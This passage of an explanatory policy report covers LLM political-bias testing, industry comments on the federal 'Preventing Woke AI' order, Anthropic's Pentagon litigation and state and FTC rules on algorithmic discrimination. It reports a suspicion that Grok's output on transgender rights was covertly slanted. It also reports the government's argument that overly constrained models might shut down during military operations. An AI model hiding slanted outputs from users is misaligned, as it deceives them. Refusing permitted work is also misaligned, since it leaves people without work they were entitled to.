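OpenAI used a related design in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five wordings, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. One question about the border, for example, used the phrase "racist border militarization", and another described a country "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking then scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The scoring covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the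 user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The highest scores among the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o.

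OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses to nonpolitical requests, such as those for recipes or computer code, so the figure doesn't show how often answers to political questions are biased. OpenAI attributed the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The company wrote the definition of bias, the reference answers and the grading instructions, so the test measures how close a model comes to OpenAI's own idea of objectivity.

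Paired prompts also miss some kinds of bias. A model could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still recommend the left-wing policy whenever a user asks what the government should do.

### The Washington Post's test and a replication

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots about 30 direct questions of that kind and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built with "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

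The results for four companies show how much depends on the method:

| Company | Public ratings, 2025 | Even-handedness in paired prompts, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest left slant | 89% | 80% |
| xAI | Second-strongest left slant | 96% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | Not tested | 70% |
| Google | Close to neutral | 97% | 7% |

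The models changed between tests, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Google still did best each time, and OpenAI did worse than most. DeepSeek and xAI looked balanced on one test and clearly slanted on another.

The Post's figures depend heavily on its instructions to the models, which included a limit of 30 words and a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test. With the Post's instructions, its author got similar results. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments then fell as the author relaxed the conditions:

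| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The author kept a question in the last row only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed a question about whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, because most Republicans would presumably also answer no. Even the Post's instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to make answers more one-sided, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, but the difference was within the margin of error.

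The word limit was a serious flaw in the Post's test, but the replication doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is unbiased. The author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers from the last row more strictly. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as favoring the left at least somewhat, but only 21.1% as failing to treat right-leaning arguments seriously. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 29.5% and zero. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to usually present both sides and then moderately favor the left. The graders came from the same two companies as the models they graded, but GPT-5.6 Sol had matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases.

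These results may not hold for models released later in 2026. A commenter on the post wrote that GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of current models on both Political Compass scales, while GPT-4o was among the most moderate. If so, OpenAI's models moved left on the questionnaire while improving, at least up to GPT-5, on the company's own test.

### Balanced answers and accurate ones

The order requires answers to be both neutral and truthful, but most of these tests reward only balance. On the question about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the US economy. This raised its score for balance but probably did not improve the answer.

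Tariffs are a more realistic example. According to the LessWrong post, there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to be harmful, and most Republicans cited it before Trump. A model that reports this evidence now scores as left-leaning because one party has changed its position. An accurate answer weighs arguments by the evidence, while a balanced one gives each side similar space. But people who agree on all the facts about the death penalty can still disagree about which values matter most, so even-handedness is a reasonable standard there. Hall told Harrison that matters of fact or principle may sometimes need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

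Training for truthfulness may give a model a political slant. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* cites a 2024 experiment by Fulay and colleagues on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models trained only to prefer truthful answers tended to lean modestly left. A vendor that worked hard on the order's first principle, truth-seeking, could therefore do worse on the second, ideological neutrality.

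The same post suggests that bias mitigation may contribute to political slant. Developers train models intensively to avoid racist and antisemitic content, much of which appears online alongside praise for Trump and links to mainstream Republican sites. The author thinks models may therefore learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions too. If so, a careless attempt to remove the slant could weaken protections against racism.

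The author offers no experiment to support this explanation. A developer could test it fairly easily by telling a model to be politically neutral and repeating the comparison of identical CVs under different names. The developer could also correct a gap in how the model rates CVs under different names and repeat the paired political prompts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured only political slant, as did OpenAI and Anthropic in their 2025 evaluations, so their results don't show whether reducing one kind of bias changes the other.

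### What companies said and changed

Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's evaluation as a response of sorts to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The order may well have made such announcements more attractive, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned it in theirs, and some of the work predated the order. Anthropic had reported political bias assessments since February 2025, five months before the order. Since early 2024 it had also trained Claude towards traits such as answering in a way that wouldn't identify it as liberal or conservative.

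The newest change Anthropic described was to Claude's system prompt, which now instructed the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. OpenAI tied its evaluation to a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together" in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and promised further work on emotionally charged questions. Neither company said it had reduced its work on racial or gender bias to make these changes. Google's models were already close to neutral in public ratings by May 2025, before the order, so the order can't explain that result.

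In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public stance. The Decoder inferred that someone had deliberately altered Grok's output on that topic, which is plausible but unproven. If someone did, and if users could not readily see the change, it would be the intentional encoding that the order prohibits.

### What industry told GSA

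Companies were more openly critical in their comments on GSA's June 2026 draft clause. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said the Unbiased AI Principles were infeasible to implement. It argued that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are too unclear to turn into technical measures and that no developer can guarantee the accuracy of a probabilistic system. It asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" and to replace undisclosed government tests with widely accepted benchmarks.

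The Alliance also identified a conflict that directly affects fairness work. The draft required contractors to improve how they detect and mitigate bias, but the neutrality principle seemed to prohibit filtering a model's outputs. The Alliance warned that compliance could make models less accurate and so produce biased results, for which the government might be legally liable. GSA's final clause addressed much of this complaint.

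The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), or ACT, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, mainly worried about unpredictable enforcement. Under the draft, a contractor might see the government's test methods only when GSA was already moving to end its contract. ACT asked that contractors get a description of the benchmarks at signing and a reasonable period to fix any problem. Without these changes, it expected companies to raise prices to cover the risk.

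ACT also called the definition of the principles unworkable because it covered the selection of training data, which no developer can avoid. This is overstated, since the draft prohibited partisan judgments, not all data selection. But a developer that added more text by or about an under-represented group could not be sure whether an official would consider that choice partisan.

Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. According to Will, it argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that a platform provider should not be held responsible for models it does not control. Microsoft was also concerned about responsibility for other developers' open models. These objections would apply to almost any duty GSA placed on a model's behaviour and do not specifically defend bias mitigation.

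### Direct signs of a chill

Two trade groups used the phrase "chilling effect". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which Will quotes, feared one on contractors' "use and adoption of AI", which is a different worry from the critics'. The Business Software Alliance's concern was closer to the critics'. It objected to requiring vendors to disclose changes made to comply with laws other than US federal ones, because many responsible AI practices serve several laws and customers at once. It predicted that the requirement would chill "proactive investment", and mentioned transparency mechanisms and human oversight among the practices concerned. But in their objections to the principles, neither the Alliance nor ACT reported that a member had dropped a test for racial or gender bias.

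System cards are a better place to look, because a developer that abandoned such tests would probably stop reporting them. A 2026 Anthropic card has separate sections for political even-handedness and for the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. Another Anthropic card uses the same two headings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists a single test under bias, a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", which checks whether the model treats users differently because of cues such as their names. The GPT-5.5 card includes the same evaluation.

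Two of the largest developers were therefore still publishing tests for bias against groups of people about a year after the order, and OpenAI had not replaced its test with one for political slant. This is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' prediction, but it doesn't show that the models treat people as fairly as before, or that the companies put as much effort into correcting problems found in testing. Showing that would require comparing scores on the same tests for models from before July 2025 and from 2026, and it remains unclear how those scores compare. It is also unclear whether Google, Meta and xAI have kept comparable tests.

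It is also unclear whether developers have cut their bias-mitigation and fairness teams. Even a confirmed cut would not show that the order caused it, because many American companies were retreating from DEI over the same period under pressure from the administration's other policies, activists and lawsuits. A company might also cut fairness staff to save money, or move them to other safety work. The timing would help to separate these causes, since the order can't explain a cut that began before July 2025. It would also help to compare developers that sell to the federal government with those that don't, since the latter should have less reason to change course if federal contracts are the motive.

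## How do the First Amendment and state discrimination laws bear on the order?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish or steer private speech, but gives it much more freedom in how it spends its own money. EFF accepts that agencies may choose to buy only services that reflect the government's views, but objects to agencies using their buying power to influence which services the public can get. The two are hard to separate when a company sells the same model to an agency and to everyone else.

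It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the order itself in court, or whether any vendor has lost a contract over its model's answers. Such a vendor would be the most natural plaintiff. The order gives private parties no right to enforce it, but a vendor could still argue that it violates the Constitution. For now, lawyers have to reason from cases about other kinds of government funding.

### Buying speech and controlling it

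The government may choose its own message. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a city refuse a religious group's monument while displaying others in the same park, because permanent monuments there were the city's own speech. A chatbot's explanations of tax rules on an agency's website are arguably government speech too. The comparison fails when the same model answers a newspaper or a school, because nobody would take those answers for the government's.

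The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions covers the harder cases. It bars the government from making people give up free speech in return for a benefit, even one it has no duty to offer. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federally funded programme, because the clinics could still do so outside it. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups taking federal money to fight HIV/AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That condition controlled speech outside the programme, because a group cannot profess a belief for a grant and disown it the rest of the time.

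The government's best argument is that the order resembles the rule in *Rust* because it sets a specification for a product and lets the developer sell any other model to anyone else. Critics can reply that the principles govern how a developer builds a model, and that a company usually makes its training choices once for all customers. A condition on those choices would then apply outside the federal contract, as the pledge did for the HIV/AIDS groups. The government's argument is stronger where a vendor can comply with a separate system prompt, and the critics' is stronger where compliance means retraining, although a court might treat the cost of a second model as a business decision, not as coercion.

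First Amendment protection also depends on whether a model's answers are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether the same holds when a company leaves those choices to AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. ACLU (2026) says that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not. On that view, a developer's guidelines for discussing abortion have a better claim to protection than its correction of a model that ranks job applicants. The First Amendment may therefore protect bias mitigation less than it protects political opinions.

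The vagueness of the phrase "ideological dogmas" is a weaker ground for a lawsuit than the complaints about it might suggest. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), artists challenged a law that required a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that unclear criteria do less harm when the government acts as a patron than when it threatens punishment. But the Court warned that it would face a different case if officials used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. Critics could cite that warning, because DEI is the only dogma the order names.

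A vendor that lost an existing contract could also claim retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish haulier said a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. The government can still win if it would have ended the contract anyway, or if its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's. The Court left open whether companies bidding for new work have the same protection, so a bidder rejected because an official disliked its model's political slant might not have this protection.

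### The dispute over Claude

Two courts disagreed in 2026 over a retaliation claim arising from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused. Trump called Anthropic "woke" and told every agency to stop using its technology. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

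In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

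On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and treated Anthropic's limits as a risk in the product. The distinction between a developer's opinions and its product's behaviour matters for any later case about a model's values, because the two are hard to separate when the developer trains its opinions into the model.

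On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. It is unclear whether the court has since decided. In the meantime, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems, while GSA has expanded its agreement to supply Claude to other agencies.

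Neither court had to interpret the "Preventing Woke AI" order. The D.C. Circuit based its ruling on a 2018 procurement security law and on claims of military risk, which judges usually defer to. An agency that dropped a chatbot because of its answers on gender would find it harder to invoke national security.

The ruling may still make vendors of all kinds more cautious. CCIA, a technology trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

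### Colorado's law

State law can put the opposite pressure on a vendor. The administration cites Colorado's law most often as an example. In 2024 the state passed the first broad US law on discrimination by AI. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful disparate impact as well as unequal treatment. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The law would therefore have overlapped with the federal order mainly where an LLM helped make such decisions, for example by screening job applicants.

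Those duties never took effect. Legislators first moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the law. On 14 May, Colorado repealed it and enacted a replacement, SB 26-189, which requires compliance from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. But the headline of a news report that civil rights groups later cited, "Discrimination Duty Dropped, Disclosure Takes Its Place", suggests a larger retreat.

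The replacement is not yet in force either. The state's attorney general published draft rules in October, covering matters such as when a company must provide meaningful human review of a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft keeps the January date. The attorney general has promised only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit, but it is unclear whether the suspension covers the new law.

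Vendors still face such duties elsewhere despite Colorado's delays. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Federal employment law has also covered disparate impact for decades, whatever tool the employer uses.

### The claim that state laws force false outputs

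Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, on 11 December 2025, the same day Vought signed the OMB memo. He argued that Colorado's 2024 law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to accept that an existing federal statute overrides it.

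The commission proposed such a statement on 1 July 2026. The FTC (2026) argued that a company deceives consumers if it distorts a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes, and that a state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the agency thinks even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers may be illegal.

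The FTC's position threatens bias mitigation more directly than any of the procurement terms. It would also apply to companies that sell nothing to the government, so the FTC could not defend it as the government choosing what to buy. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) argued that the position ignores Supreme Court rulings that protect editorial choices and new media. The FTC's best answer is that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Fentonmiller replied that the agency had not identified any deceived consumers.

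According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be able to avoid deception by telling the truth about its model's aims. The law firm BCLP (2026) noted that policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July, and it is unclear whether the FTC has issued a final version.

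The dispute over accuracy is about what a company does after it finds a disparity. Suppose a tenant-screening model rejects 40% of Black applicants and 25% of white ones. Measuring that gap doesn't change the model's outputs. The developer might then find that the model penalises anyone ever named in an eviction case, including tenants who won. If dropping the cases that tenants won narrows the gap and the model predicts missed rent at least as well as before, the developer has lost no accuracy. If the developer instead raised every Black applicant's score until the approval rates matched, it could make individual predictions less accurate and would treat people differently because of race.

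Disparate impact law does not generally require equal results. Under federal employment law, an employer may keep a practice with unequal effects if the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, unless the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that does less harm. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups told the FTC that bias makes models less accurate, as EFF had argued earlier about the order. They called it bizarre to treat a company as deceptive for trying to fix a system that approves white tenants and rejects similar Black tenants.

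The administration worries about the incentives these laws create. The FTC has separately announced that it will never bring disparate impact claims, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that such liability "pushes businesses to make race-based decisions" to protect themselves. New Haven, Connecticut, made such a decision when it threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had passed and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). A developer might equalise a model's scores out of the same fear. But the remedy is to forbid that crude correction, as the Court did, which would still allow developers to test their models. The claim that these laws force false outputs is therefore plausible for some ways of complying but wrong as a general description.

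The argument is even weaker against Colorado's replacement law. If the state has dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, it is hard to see which truthful output the law would require a company to change.

### Disclosing changes made for other governments

These state laws matter for federal contracts because Vought's memo lets agencies ask a vendor which changes it made to comply with other governments' laws. Disclosing such a change is not in itself a breach.

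A vendor might retrain its hiring model to satisfy Illinois law and then bid for a federal contract. If the agency asked, the vendor would have to describe the retraining. The president has declared it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). An official might see the retraining as ordinary legal compliance or as a state's ideology built into the product. The vendor could keep a separate federal version, but if that version left out the retraining, an agency that used it to hire people could face discrimination claims.

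Disclosure also protects the vendor under both the order's exception for visible judgments and the FTC's proposal. However, giving a document to a contracting officer does not inform the public, so the vendor might also have to publish the information to satisfy the FTC. The civil rights groups predicted that companies would respond to this kind of uncertainty by rolling back compliance with civil rights law. A vendor that did so would reduce a speculative federal risk but take on a more definite one under state law.

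### The risk of fraud claims

A vendor that hides such a change may face a greater risk. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement material to one, can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. An engineer who knows how a company trained its model could therefore bring a case even if the agency was satisfied.

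Vought's advice that agencies mark certain requirements "material to eligibility and payment" helps such a plaintiff. A false statement counts only if it is material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), therefore warned vendors of liability under the Act, as well as bid protests and suspension or debarment from federal contracting. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called materiality a "demanding" standard and held that the government cannot meet it just by designating a requirement as a condition of payment. If an agency knew about a problem and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the problem was not material. Vought also gave the label a narrower purpose, to support termination.

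The language therefore makes suits more likely, but they would still be hard to win. A plaintiff would struggle to prove fraud from a slanted answer, because people disagree about what neutrality means and the plaintiff must show that the vendor knew its claim was false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), however, the Court held that the test is what the company actually believed, even if a lawyer could later find a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule. Internal messages in which employees admitted that a model broke the principles would hurt a vendor that had certified compliance.

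False statements of fact are a more realistic danger. A vendor might invent a benchmark score, omit results it had agreed to provide, or falsely deny having changed its model for Illinois. These cases would not depend on the meaning of "woke", and a vendor that tested for racial bias and accurately reported the results would have little to fear from them. It is unclear whether anyone has filed such a suit, partly because whistleblower complaints begin under seal and can stay secret for years.
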